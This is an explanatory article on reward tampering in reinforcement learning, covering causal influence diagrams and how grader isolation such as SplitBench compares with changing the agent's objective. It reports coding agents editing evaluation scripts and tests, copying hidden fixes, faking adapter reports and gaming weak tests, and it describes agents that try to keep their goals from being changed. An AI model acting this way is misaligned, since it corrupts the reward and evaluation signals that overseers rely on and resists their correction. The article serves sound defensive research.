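# Removing the opportunity to tamper with reward versus removing the incentive

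## What reward tampering is and where it can be stopped

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Training favors whatever behavior brings the largest total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A self-driving car might gain points for reaching its destination and lose points for breaking traffic rules. Nobody tells the agent how to play or drive, so the reward has to reflect everything the designer wants.

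Reward tampering occurs when an agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward. An agent that acts in the real world shares that world with the computer that calculates its reward, the sensors that supply the calculation and the people whose ratings adjust it. Interfering with any of these may bring more reward than doing the task. Some researchers try to remove the opportunity to tamper by blocking the agent's access to the reward process, for instance by isolating or encrypting the reward function. Others try to remove the incentive by changing what the agent optimizes, so that it gains nothing from interfering. An agent can have either the opportunity or the incentive without the other, and a type of causal graph defines the difference precisely.

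### Tampering, gaming and correction

A reward function is a rule that assigns a reward to each state of the environment. The intended reward function is the rule that would encourage the task the designer has in mind. The implemented reward function is the rule running at a given time, which may differ from the intended one. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write the implemented function at step t as Θₜ and the intended one as Θ\*. In state Sₜ the agent receives R(Sₜ; Θₜ), while the designer cares about R(Sₜ; Θ\*). Θₜ has a time index because the implemented function can change during an episode, and the agent's own actions may change it.

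The reward process is everything that produces the reward an agent receives: the reward function, its inputs, and any human feedback used to update the function.

Reward function tampering means changing the implemented reward function or the feedback that trains it. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter point out in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that an agent could in principle use this bug to redefine the score. When users train the reward function with ratings, an agent could also tamper with it by keeping them from giving feedback or by manipulating them into rating its work higher than it deserves.

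In input tampering, the agent leaves the reward function alone but falsifies the information about the world that reaches it. In one of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving.

Reward gaming is different again, since the agent earns unintended reward from a flawed reward function without interfering with the reward process. A recent example uses Boat Race, a small grid environment that Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built to test safety properties in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent is meant to travel laps around a circuit, and it collects reward by stepping onto arrow tiles along the way. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave several language models a text version of the environment. From step 36 on, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly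 stepped onto a single arrow tile and back off, collecting reward without getting any further around the track. It did not change how the environment computed reward. The prompt did not state the goal, so the model may simply have been confused, but Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps under the same prompt.

The border between gaming and input tampering is not perfectly clean. Each environment in the suite of Leike and colleagues has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures the behavior the designers wanted. In Tomato Watering, one tile makes dry tomatoes look watered to an agent standing on it. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 there against a hidden score of 3.41, a gap that Çağatan and Zhao read as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. One could call that gaming, and Everitt and Hutter do treat input tampering as a special variety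 of gaming in which false input fools the reward function. It is still worth its own name, because the agent has altered part of the reward process, and a designer can ask whether to block the alteration or make it worthless. Neither remedy applies to the boat that goes back and forth. The remedy there is a better reward function. (Many writers use "reward hacking" for all of these at once.)

The definition says "improper" because not every change to the reward process is tampering. A user who notices that the reward function is wrong and fixes it has changed the reward process too, and designers usually want an agent that accepts such a correction. The difference depends on who started the change and whether the designer allows it. Tampering therefore cannot be identified from the mathematics of the environment alone. The usual model, a Markov decision process, lists states, actions, transition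 probabilities and rewards, but does not label any part of the state as "the reward function". Someone has to add that interpretation and specify which influences on that part are acceptable. Everitt and Hutter do so by defining a set of permitted state-action pairs.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal graph draws variables as nodes and direct causal effects as arrows, with no loops. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with added nodes for the agent's decisions and for what it maximizes, which gives three kinds of node:

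- Decision nodes, drawn as squares, stand for what the agent chooses.
- Utility nodes, usually diamonds, stand for the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximizes. In reinforcement learning these are the rewards.
- Chance nodes, drawn as circles, stand for everything else.

An arrow into a chance node or a utility node represents a causal effect. An arrow into a decision node, usually drawn as a dotted line, means that the agent knows the value of the node the arrow starts from when it chooses.

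*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recommender system that decides which posts to show a user and whose utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions, so the diagram contains the chain posts → opinions → clicks. The designers want the system to serve the opinions users already have, but they don't want it to make users more emotional so that their clicks are easier to predict.

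The notion that captures this worry is the instrumental control incentive, an agent's incentive to influence a variable that it can affect and that in turn affects its utility. To make it precise, suppose the agent follows an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions that maximizes expected utility). Pick some alternative decision d, and let X(d) be the value that the variable X would have taken under d. Now imagine that X takes the value X(d) while the decision itself reaches everything else in the world as before. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, in a situation where the agent has observed c, if for every optimal policy some d gives

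E[U with X set to X(d) | c] ≠ E[U | c],

where U is total utility. In words, the agent's influence on X, taken apart from all its other effects, makes a difference to its utility.

Checking directly for an instrumental control incentive on a variable X requires full knowledge of the probabilities. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits such an incentive if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node, so the graph alone gives a usable test. For the recommender, both opinions and clicks lie on such a path.

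Saying that a diagram "admits" an incentive is weaker than saying that the agent "has" one. A diagram shows which variables can affect which, but not how strongly or whether the effect is positive or negative. It admits an incentive if at least one way of filling in the numbers would produce it. If no path runs from the decision through X to utility, the theorem guarantees that no choice of numbers creates the incentive, because either the agent cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility. If there is such a path, the theorem shows only that the incentive is possible. Its proof constructs a case in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and every other variable is 0. The decision is either 0 or 1, and utility equals the decision. The optimal choice is 1, which yields a utility of 1, but setting X as though the agent had chosen 0 lowers utility to 0. This difference in expected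 utility means that the incentive exists in that case. It may not exist in another case with the same arrows. For example, Everitt and Hutter note that if the implemented reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, an agent gains nothing by changing it, even though the path is there.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but can never prove that one is present. Leaving out an arrow is a strong claim that one thing has no direct effect on another, and if that claim is false, the diagram no longer guarantees that the incentive is absent. The diagram also doesn't rank incentives by strength, a limit that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

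The definition also ignores side effects. If a variable has no effect on utility, there is no incentive on it, even if every optimal policy would change it in the same way. So an agent with no incentive to alter its reward function might still alter it by accident, much as a robot might knock over a server. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes intended effects from side effects. On its account, an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it would have been just as happy with another action that was guaranteed to bring the outcome about. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money intends to get the money, since he would leave the garage standing if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend to destroy the neighbor's car that burns with it. Intention concerns the reasons behind the policy an agent actually follows, while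 an instrumental control incentive concerns what optimal policies would gain or lose by controlling a variable. The paper nonetheless proves that both have the same graphical test, a path from the decision through the outcome to utility.

### Two places to cut the path

Reward function tampering has a simple shape in these diagrams. An action at one step can affect the reward function at the next, and that function determines later reward:

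action → reward function → reward.

A second route runs from the action through the state of the world to the reward. The designer wants the agent to use this route because it represents doing the task. Input tampering takes a slightly longer route, from the action to the link between world and observation, then to the observation, then to the reward. In each case, the designer wants to break the tampering route and leave the intended one working.

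One way to prevent tampering is to remove the arrow from action to reward function with an access restriction, which stops the agent from reading or changing part of the reward process. Designers can try to do this by calculating reward on a separate machine, with no connection the agent can use. The agent's reward still depends on the reward function, but the agent has no opportunity to change that function.

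The other way is to remove the arrow from the changed reward function to whatever the agent maximizes. This is incentive removal, which means designing the objective or learning rule so that tampering gains the agent nothing. The agent may still be able to rewrite the reward function, but its utility doesn't depend on the rewritten version.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) applies this second kind of cut to the recommender. The incentive to change a user's opinions needs two links: the posts must influence opinions, and the changed opinions must influence what the system maximizes. Little can be done about the influence of posts on people. But the designers can reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Changing the user's mind then adds nothing to the score. This works only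 if the predictions are free of the posts' effect on opinions. If the click model learned from users whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted, the score may still depend indirectly on that effect. Carey and colleagues suggest training the model on data in which each user saw only one post. They also warn more generally that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable serves as a proxy for it.

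*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a question-answering system designed never to have both the incentive and the ability to influence the world through its answers. If a system earns reward for correct predictions and people act on them, it can earn reward with a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors flee, and the company goes bankrupt. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called a counterfactual oracle, in which the operators toss a biased coin after each question. On heads, they read the answer and set the reward to 0 whatever happens. This cuts the arrows into reward in the causal diagram and removes the incentive to influence the world. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with the truth and gives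 the reward. The incentive remains, but the system lacks the ability because an unread answer cannot affect the stock market.

### What an agent would gain if it could

If either cut removes the instrumental control incentive, one might wonder why the choice between them matters. The answer lies in a different quantity, value of control, which is the utility an agent would gain if it could set a variable, whether or not it can now. A variable X has positive value of control when

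max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U with X following g],

where π is the agent's policy and g is any new rule for how X depends on its own causes. The left side is the best the agent can do with its decision alone. The right side is the best it could do if someone also handed it control of X.

In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues called a positive value of control an "intervention incentive" and proved a graphical criterion for it. *Agent Incentives* restates the result using the older term, "value of control". A diagram admits positive value of control on X if and only if a directed path from X to a utility node remains after deleting every information link that cannot help the agent decide. A control incentive requires a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node, whereas positive value of control requires only the part from X onward.

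The older label was confusing, and Carey and colleagues objected to using the notion as a guide to behavior. By this measure, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even though it has no move that would make this happen. The objection is right when the goal is to predict the program's moves. But a designer judging a barrier around a reward process needs to know what the agent would do with a power it lacks.

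| Diagram | Can the agent change the reward function? | Instrumental control incentive on it | Value of control over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path intact | yes | possible | possible |
| No arrow from action to reward function | no | none | possible |
| No arrow from reward function to utility | yes | none | none |

An access restriction can remove the control incentive even though the agent would still gain from control if it got it. That potential gain doesn't matter if the agent really has no way of affecting the variable, but a diagram usually simplifies and may leave out a route. Everitt and colleagues give the example of the Super Mario bug. The designers of the game environment would have drawn no arrow from the controller to the game's code, yet a sequence of button presses turned out to affect the code. Once such a route exists, the arrow is back, and the control incentive may come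 back with it. (A more detailed diagram can show the barrier itself as a variable the agent might affect.) Cutting the arrow into utility avoids this risk, because the agent would gain nothing from control even if it found a new route, but the designer may have failed to cut the arrow in the actual training setup.

Control of X can also be valuable because it would give the agent better information. The path test covers this case too, since the path from X to utility runs through the agent's own decision. In a fitness example from the 2019 paper, a system recommends calorie intake based on a step counter. Improved firmware for the counter would be valuable because it would make the recommendation more accurate. This kind of interest in the reward process can be harmless or even welcome.

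All the criteria above, including those from the 2019, 2020 and 2021 papers and the later result on intention, are proved only for diagrams with a single decision. This restriction is fairly mild, because one decision node can represent the choice of a whole policy at the start of an episode, and an analyst can also fix the agent's later policies in advance and study one decision at a time. But the theorems don't directly apply to a diagram in which an agent acts, sees its reward function change and then acts again, because that diagram has several decisions. Everitt and Hutter draw such multi-step diagrams and conclude only that a standard agent "may" have tampering as an instrumental goal. Whether it does in a given case has to be calculated with specific numbers.

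### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter give an example small enough to work through by hand. The environment is a gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one square at a time. It resembles the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the player pushes objects around. The board holds two rocks, one diamond and a goal area. The designer wants the diamond in the goal area and the rocks kept out.

The reward function sits on the board too, in the form of two parameters, one for rocks and one for diamonds. Each parameter is either +1 or −1, and at every step the agent receives

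reward = (diamond parameter × diamonds in goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in goal area).

Each parameter has its own tile, and the parameter flips sign when the agent stands on it. When the agent visits a third tile, the user sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The implemented reward function starts out wrong, with rocks worth +1 and diamonds −1, so the designer is relying on the agent to visit the user's tile and have the function corrected. The agent is therefore not permitted to step on the parameter tiles or to steer around the user.

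The agent has three courses worth comparing. The last column of the table scores each one with the intended reward function.

| Course | Rock and diamond parameters | In the goal area | Reward received per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and keep the initial parameters | +1, −1 | two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Accept the user's correction | −1, +1 | one diamond | 1 | 1 |
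| Set both parameters to +1 | +1, +1 | two rocks and the diamond | 3 | −1 |

No course of action can yield a reward above 3, since there are three objects and each is worth at most 1. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which maximizes the reward it will actually receive, therefore tampers. It avoids the user, steps on the diamond tile once to flip that parameter to +1, and pushes everything into the goal area. If enough steps remain in the episode, the extra reward at each step more than makes up for the time the detour takes. The agent gets the least reward from accepting the correction, which is the only course of action that serves the designer.

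The same arithmetic applies when the agent tampers with feedback instead of flipping a parameter. Everitt and Hutter give a simpler example with no board, in which the agent can try to gather a diamond, try to gather a rock, or ask someone which of the two it should gather. It can ask an expert, who tells the truth, or a fool, who always answers "rock". The agent earns 1 each time it gathers what the latest answer named. Trying to gather a rock always succeeds, while trying to gather a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time. Suppose the user wants diamonds and the expert has already said so, with two actions left. Trying for a diamond twice has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Asking the fool and then gathering a rock earns 0 + 1 = 1. The standard agent asks the fool, because the fool's answer makes the reward easier to get.

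These calculations are about an optimal agent and don't show that a trained agent would learn to tamper, but one did in an experiment that Everitt and colleagues describe in their blog post. They used a variant of the gridworld in which the initial reward function is correct and words on the board spell out what earns reward, a mechanism taken from the puzzle game Baba Is You. The agent can push the words, and the board has more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word so that rocks counted, and then collected rocks. An agent that scored its plans with the reward function in force at the time did not tamper. The tampering agent collected more reward, so its failure was visible only when the experimenters measured how well each agent collected diamonds.

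## The case for blocking access to the reward process

If the designer had fixed the words on the board in place, the agent in that experiment would have had to collect diamonds, even with the same training. Many engineers who build graders for coding agents, the programs that check and score the agents' work, take this approach. They treat the grader as infrastructure that needs protection and the agent as an untrusted user with access to a computer.

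Most of their work concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for measuring what agents can do. Developers train agents on the same kinds of task, using the score as the reward, so a barrier that protects a benchmark can usually protect a training run too.

### What a barrier offers

A barrier works with any learning algorithm, because it changes what the agent can reach without changing the training objective. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for a production coding agent, which works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The training system puts the checking program into the sandbox only after the agent exits, then runs it and deletes it. The reward is still 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a training system that also needed no new objective and runs a coding agent's unmodified software.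 Each trial gets a fresh sandbox, and a separate process with higher privileges enforces the network limits, so the agent cannot lift them.

A designer can also build a barrier without knowing why an agent interferes, and the barrier stops accidents too. The agent in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) learns to write programs that a verifier can prove correct, but some of its programs send the verifier's solver into a search that never finishes. Each check runs in its own sandbox with limits on time and memory, so such a program uses up one of the agent's turns but cannot disturb other episodes or the training process.

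In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents built on two open language models to improve machine-learning programs in a workspace that also held the evaluation script. The agents changed the script in half of the episodes without being told to cheat. This count includes every edit to the script, so some may have been clumsy rather than dishonest. Scoring with a clean copy kept outside the workspace made all the edits harmless but added about 25–31% to the median running time.

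Engineers can also test a barrier by attacking it. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) requires that, before release, a grader give 1 to every honest solution in a prepared set and 0 to every scripted cheat. The three released tasks come with four honest solutions and 40 cheats, and each newly discovered hole becomes another cheat that the next version must reject. The honest solutions matter as much as the cheats, because a grader that gave 0 to everything would reject every cheat but be useless.

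Ghosh's graders also protect the evidence from the agent. A process outside the agent's reach logs each command and network request and signs the log cryptographically, so that any later edit can be detected. An offline program then computes the reward from the log and the final state of the task's services. In one task, agents had to replace a leaked key without opening other services' secrets. Three Claude models opened a file containing those secrets in 11 of 24 episodes, each time by searching the whole repository for the key. A grader that checked only the end result would have missed this. When Ghosh restated the rule at that step of the instructions, the count fell to 0 of 24, which suggests that the models had misunderstood the rule.

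### Least privilege and the kinds of restriction

The principle of least privilege, from computer security, is to give each part of a system only the access it needs to do its job. A coding agent needs the task description, the files it has to edit and somewhere to run its own programs. It does not need permission to edit the tests used to grade it, read the expected answers or write to the file that records its score. A designer can withhold each of these permissions separately.

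| Restriction | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only tests and graders | The checks, against editing | Code written to fit only the visible tests |
| Hidden tests | The checks, against reading and copying | Answers that the agent can find elsewhere |
| An account with few permissions | The score file and other private files | Anything the account may still change |
| A separate environment for grading | The grader, against files and programs the agent left behind | Whatever the agent hands in |
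| Expected answers held outside the grading environment | The verdict, against forged test results | Tests that accept bad work |
| Network limits | Answers that are available online | Misuse of services the agent may still use |
| A fresh environment for each test | Each result, against interference from other tests | Interference within one test |

Some of these restrictions mainly stop an agent from reading information rather than changing it. An agent that copies a hidden answer leaves the reward process intact, but its reward no longer reflects its work. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a connection bug in Ansible, a tool for managing servers. The agent's environment happened to contain both the official fix and the hidden tests. The agent found them and submitted the fix as its own.

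Each restriction tends to block only one route. Atinafu and Cohen also ran scripted attacks that both altered the evaluation and read the held-out test data. With no restrictions, both attacks succeeded in every episode. Scoring with the clean copy stopped only the alteration, and denying access to the test data stopped only the reading. With both restrictions in place, the overall success of the attacks fell to zero.

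Restrictions can also interfere with honest work. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) rewrote tests to contradict the task description, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but agents then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only instead restored performance on the original tasks. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, but it could not stop an agent from writing code that recognized particular tests and returned the outputs they required.

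Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, compared six restrictions on a larger scale. Human annotators had identified 419 exploits in public agent runs, spread over 178 task packages, and the researchers asked which of these each restriction alone would have made impossible. A separate environment for the grader came out far ahead. It removed the route in 82–95% of the affected packages in each of four categories:

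- seeing protected information
- controlling the grader's files
- slipping undeclared material into grading
- supplying the score from an untrusted source

Hiding the grader's files had most of the same effect on protected information. Making files read-only closed about a third of the routes to controlling the grader's files, and using an account with few permissions closed about half. Blocking the network closed only 2%, because nearly all the exploits in this collection were local. These figures count closed routes rather than results from new runs, so an agent that lost one route might have found another.

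Two categories did not change under any restriction: graders that treat a crash or a missing result as a pass, and tests that do not measure what their authors intended.

### Why grading code is hard to isolate

To find out whether a program works, a grader usually has to run it. So the agent's code runs inside the grading environment after the agent has stopped, and it can alter the tests or falsely report success. In one proof-writing task that Zheng and colleagues examined, the grader had its own environment, but the agent's submission disabled the check that the grader's verdict depended on. The submission arrived through the proper channel and received full reward.

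Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested how well graders resist tampering when they run in a separate environment. They moved the graders of 102 command-line tasks into their own sandboxes and had Claude Opus 5 attack them. When the attacker had hints from published exploits, its success rate per attempt fell from 95.4% to 18.3%. When it could read the grader's code, the rate fell only from 99.3% to 96.1%. The researchers then had a weaker model alternately attack and repair the graders. They accepted a repair only if the available honest solutions still passed and a new solver could still complete the task. After these repairs, the attacker that could read the code succeeded in 63.1% of attempts, while honest solve rates stayed within about two percentage points of their original level.

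*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark that grades long chains of programming work, combines several safeguards. Its graders rebuild each program from source and run it under an account that can neither write the reward nor read the expected outputs. They stop the agent's processes before computing the reward. A failed build or a missing test earns 0, so an agent gains nothing by breaking the grader. The team also attacked its own graders during development. In an early version, a program left running by the attacker could overwrite the recorded score, so the score now travels through a channel that the agent cannot write to.

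*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) grades inside the agent's own environment, where a language model inspects and runs the finished work. To compensate, it withholds the grading criteria until the agent has finished, and test results count as evidence for the grading model but do not set the score. The grade comes directly from that model's output, not from a file the agent could have changed. In *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents search for better solutions over many attempts and need to see a score after each one. The system keeps the grader's code in a private directory, so the agents can submit work and see scores but cannot read or edit the code. Qu and colleagues say only that this reduces the opportunities for reward hacking.

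### How SplitBench separates running from judging

Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) wrote *Who Grades the Agent?* after an automated audit had obtained near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving the tasks. They assume that the agent's code will take over whatever environment runs it, so their framework, SplitBench, runs the tests in one place and judges the results in another. The agent works in an agent environment, and its finished code runs in a separate evaluation environment, which SplitBench treats as hostile. A trusted program called the Oracle holds the expected answers and judges the results.

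One of their examples is a task in which the agent extends the interpreter of a small scripting language. The expression `"abcdef"[::2]`, which takes every second letter, should give "ace". The original test keeps the expression, the expected value and the comparison in one file, which runs alongside the agent's code. SplitBench takes them apart:

1. The agent edits the interpreter in its own environment. It can try out any expressions it likes, but these trials do not count toward the verdict.
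2. When the agent stops, SplitBench shuts the environment down and collects the files the agent changed, within limits on their location, number and size. Test files and running programs stay behind.
3. SplitBench copies the collected files onto a clean copy of the original task environment and builds the interpreter.
4. For each test case, it starts a fresh evaluation environment with no network access. The Oracle releases the inputs for that case, such as `"abcdef"[::2]`, and keeps the expected values.
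5. A small program called the adapter runs the interpreter on those inputs and returns whatever comes out.
6. SplitBench checks that the returned data has the declared format and size. A crash, a timeout or malformed data counts as a failure.
7. The Oracle compares the returned values with the expected ones. The agent passes only if every case passes.

The agent's code can replace the adapter, but falsely reporting that the tests passed doesn't help, because the Oracle compares values. The code has to return the right values for inputs it first receives during grading, which means solving the task if the tests are good. When a test uses random inputs, SplitBench generates them from a secret number. The grading code can be public except for that number and the hidden test data.

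Least privilege also applies to network access. An agent reaches its language model through a relay that adds the account credentials, so the agent never holds a key that it could use elsewhere. A separate gateway lets the agent reach only the websites allowed for its task.

### What the tests of SplitBench found

Houlamy and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 convert tasks from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, keeping the original instructions and tests. It converted 180 of the 202 tasks, at a median cost of about $10 each. Most of the others either needed something that files can't contain, such as a running service, or had a speed target.

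They then had two other models attempt the tasks honestly and graded the same finished work with both SplitBench and the original graders. The verdicts agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the test files to fit its own code or had added tests that did not compile. The original graders ran those files, while SplitBench used the benchmark's own tests. Nobody had asked these agents to attack anything, so the barrier seems to have caught interference that arose in ordinary work.

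As part of each conversion, the converting model wrote attacks suited to the task. The original graders accepted 230 of these 429 attacks, so over half worked on graders already in use. SplitBench accepted none, but that result is less informative because the researchers included a conversion only if it rejected all of its attacks.

In a separate, harder test, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass each converted task without solving it, once with a general description of SplitBench and once with the task's grading code as well. It never had the hidden answers. The model's own safeguards stopped some attempts. With only the description, it completed 139 attempts, of which SplitBench rejected 117 (84%). With the grading code as well, it completed 168, of which SplitBench rejected 126 (75%).

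| How an attempt passed | With the description only | With the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| A faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| An error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| A flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

The secure grader rejected only 75% of attempts, but most of those that passed did not tamper with anything. In one task, the agent has to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checks only whether the right number appears somewhere in the file, so one attempt passed by listing every number below ten million. The grader ran as written, on the file it was supposed to read. This is reward gaming, like the boat that goes back and forth over one tile. The original graders passed 40 of the 47 submissions that exploited weak tests, and blocking access to the graders would not change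 that.

The faked implementations are harder to dismiss. The adapter has to load the agent's code to run it, and once loaded, the code produced acceptable results without the feature the task asked for. In one case it replaced part of the adapter, and in another it wrote the adapter's report itself. Houlamy and colleagues do not count these as flaws in SplitBench, because the Oracle checks the values it receives and has no information about how the code produced them. But at least these two cases are successful input tampering. The attacker could infer from the task and the Oracle's code which results would pass.

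### What the guarantee rests on

SplitBench's guarantee depends on the isolation mechanism. The framework runs on Docker, whose containers share the host computer's operating system kernel, and a kernel exploit could defeat every boundary at once. The campaign did not test for such an exploit. The attacker had instructions not to try to escape its container or attack the relay, the gateway or the host machine, because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it. The researchers separately reviewed the code of the relay, the gateway and the container configuration.

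The guarantee also depends on the task authors, who have to write tests that reject bad work and keep the answers secret. Both converted benchmarks are public, so an agent may have learned an answer in training or may find it on a site it is allowed to use. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) keeps some grader components and test data behind an access agreement to avoid this. Of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, 87 still rely on the original test program's report to check that existing features still work. An agent could forge those results, although the Oracle still judges the requested feature by its values.

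Finally, the trusted code has to be correct. This is partly an advantage, because people can inspect the code, attack it and fix the problems they find. The reviewing model returned findings on 173 of the 180 conversions before approving them, and in 67 tasks at least one finding was a security problem. It still missed a comment in one Oracle's code that stated the expected answer, and the attacker passed by reading it.

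## The case for removing the incentive: scoring plans with the current reward function

Engineers can fix a flaw like the telltale comment in SplitBench's grading code only after somebody finds it, and a more capable agent may find it first. Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna therefore do not expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely as agents improve. They propose changing what the agent maximizes so that tampering no longer helps it reach its goal. Even if the agent then gets better at finding ways to tamper, it has no reason to use them.

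They don't try to prove their forecast about barriers, which is a judgment. Their claims about incentives are more exact, but each holds only under the assumptions they state.

### Where the idea comes from

Everitt and Hutter think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter reward function tampering. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, the part that assigns a value to outcomes. The program makes a change only after proving that the change is useful according to its current utility function. A rewrite that made every outcome count as perfect would usually fail this test, because the program would then stop working toward its current goal.

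In 2011 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied agents that can modify themselves and judge the future by their current utility function. Their companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, notes that the Gödel machine's test would not stop an agent from falsifying its own observations, so input tampering needs a separate remedy. Daniel Dewey took a different approach that year with his "value learning" agent, which, as *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, tries to optimize an unknown true utility function that it must learn about.

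Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what difference the choice of utility function makes. One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. They compared three agents:

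- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It types the command. They proved that no other policy can do better by its standard, since it then gets the highest possible utility at every step.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function and assumes that it will go on following its present policy. It is indifferent to the command, because it expects to play equally good chess either way.
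- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it correctly predicts how a change would affect its later behavior. It leaves the command alone, because a version of itself that was always satisfied would win fewer games.

The main theorem is that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy modifies itself only in ways that keep its actions optimal under the original utility function. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown that at least one optimal policy makes no modifications. The new theorem covers every optimal policy, which matters more for safety because a designer can't choose which one the agent ends up with.

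### Changing one index

A standard agent at step k, in an episode that ends at step m, maximizes the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ).

Each future state counts for whatever the reward function in force at that time will pay. The agent can therefore raise the total by changing the states or by changing the functions. Current-reward-function optimization replaces this with

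R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

In shorter notation, the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) becomes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). The current reward function scores every future state, including states in which a different function would be running.

In its simplest form, the planning algorithm goes like this:

1. Observe the current state Sₖ and the current reward function Θₖ.
2. For each policy under consideration, predict the states that would follow.
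3. Look up what Θₖ would pay in each predicted state and add up the results.
4. Take the first action of the policy with the highest expected total.
5. At the next step, start again with whatever reward function is then in force.

The standard agent's algorithm differs only in that it predicts the rewards themselves. If its predictions are good enough to cover the effects of tampering, it will predict that tampering increases reward.

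The new algorithm needs query access to the reward function, meaning the agent can find out what reward the function would assign to a state that has not occurred. Everitt and colleagues believe that most model-based algorithms, which plan by predicting what will happen, would be fairly easy to convert. Model-free algorithms are harder to convert because they learn directly from the rewards they receive and never predict future states.

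The agent in the experiment with the pushable words was nevertheless model-free. It learned one estimate of how many rocks would end up in the goal area and another for diamonds, and the current reward function determined which of the two it maximized. This is simple when a reward function can only count rocks or diamonds, but it is less clear how to do it when nobody can list in advance everything a future reward function might count.

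The agent cannot tamper with Θₖ itself, because Θₖ is already in place when the agent chooses its action. The agent would gain if Θₖ were easier to satisfy, so in the language of causal influence diagrams, control over Θₖ has positive value. The design therefore still relies on something being out of the agent's reach, but the order of events in time protects Θₖ, and no exploit can reverse that order.

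The algorithm also only has to be able to query the reward function, so it doesn't depend on an analyst's decision to label part of the world as that function.

### A goal that can change

The agent switches to the new reward function whenever the old one changes, so it can end up undoing its own work. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, it might push rocks into the goal area until its reward function is corrected, then push them out to make room for the diamond. Everitt and Hutter call this time inconsistency. In their diagram, the agent at each step is a separate agent with its own rewards, so the agent at step 1 has to make an assumption about how the later ones will act.

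A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) predicts that its later actions will follow the later reward functions. This is the realistic agent of the 2016 paper. It creates a new path in the diagram:

action → next reward function → next action → state → reward according to the current function.

The next reward function no longer gives the agent any reward, but it still determines what the agent does next. Keeping that function unchanged ensures that the agent's later actions will serve its current goal. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems in general would try to preserve their goals for this reason. To plan this way, the agent has to work backward from the end of the episode. It first finds the best last action for every possible state and reward function, then the best second-to-last action given those results, and so on.

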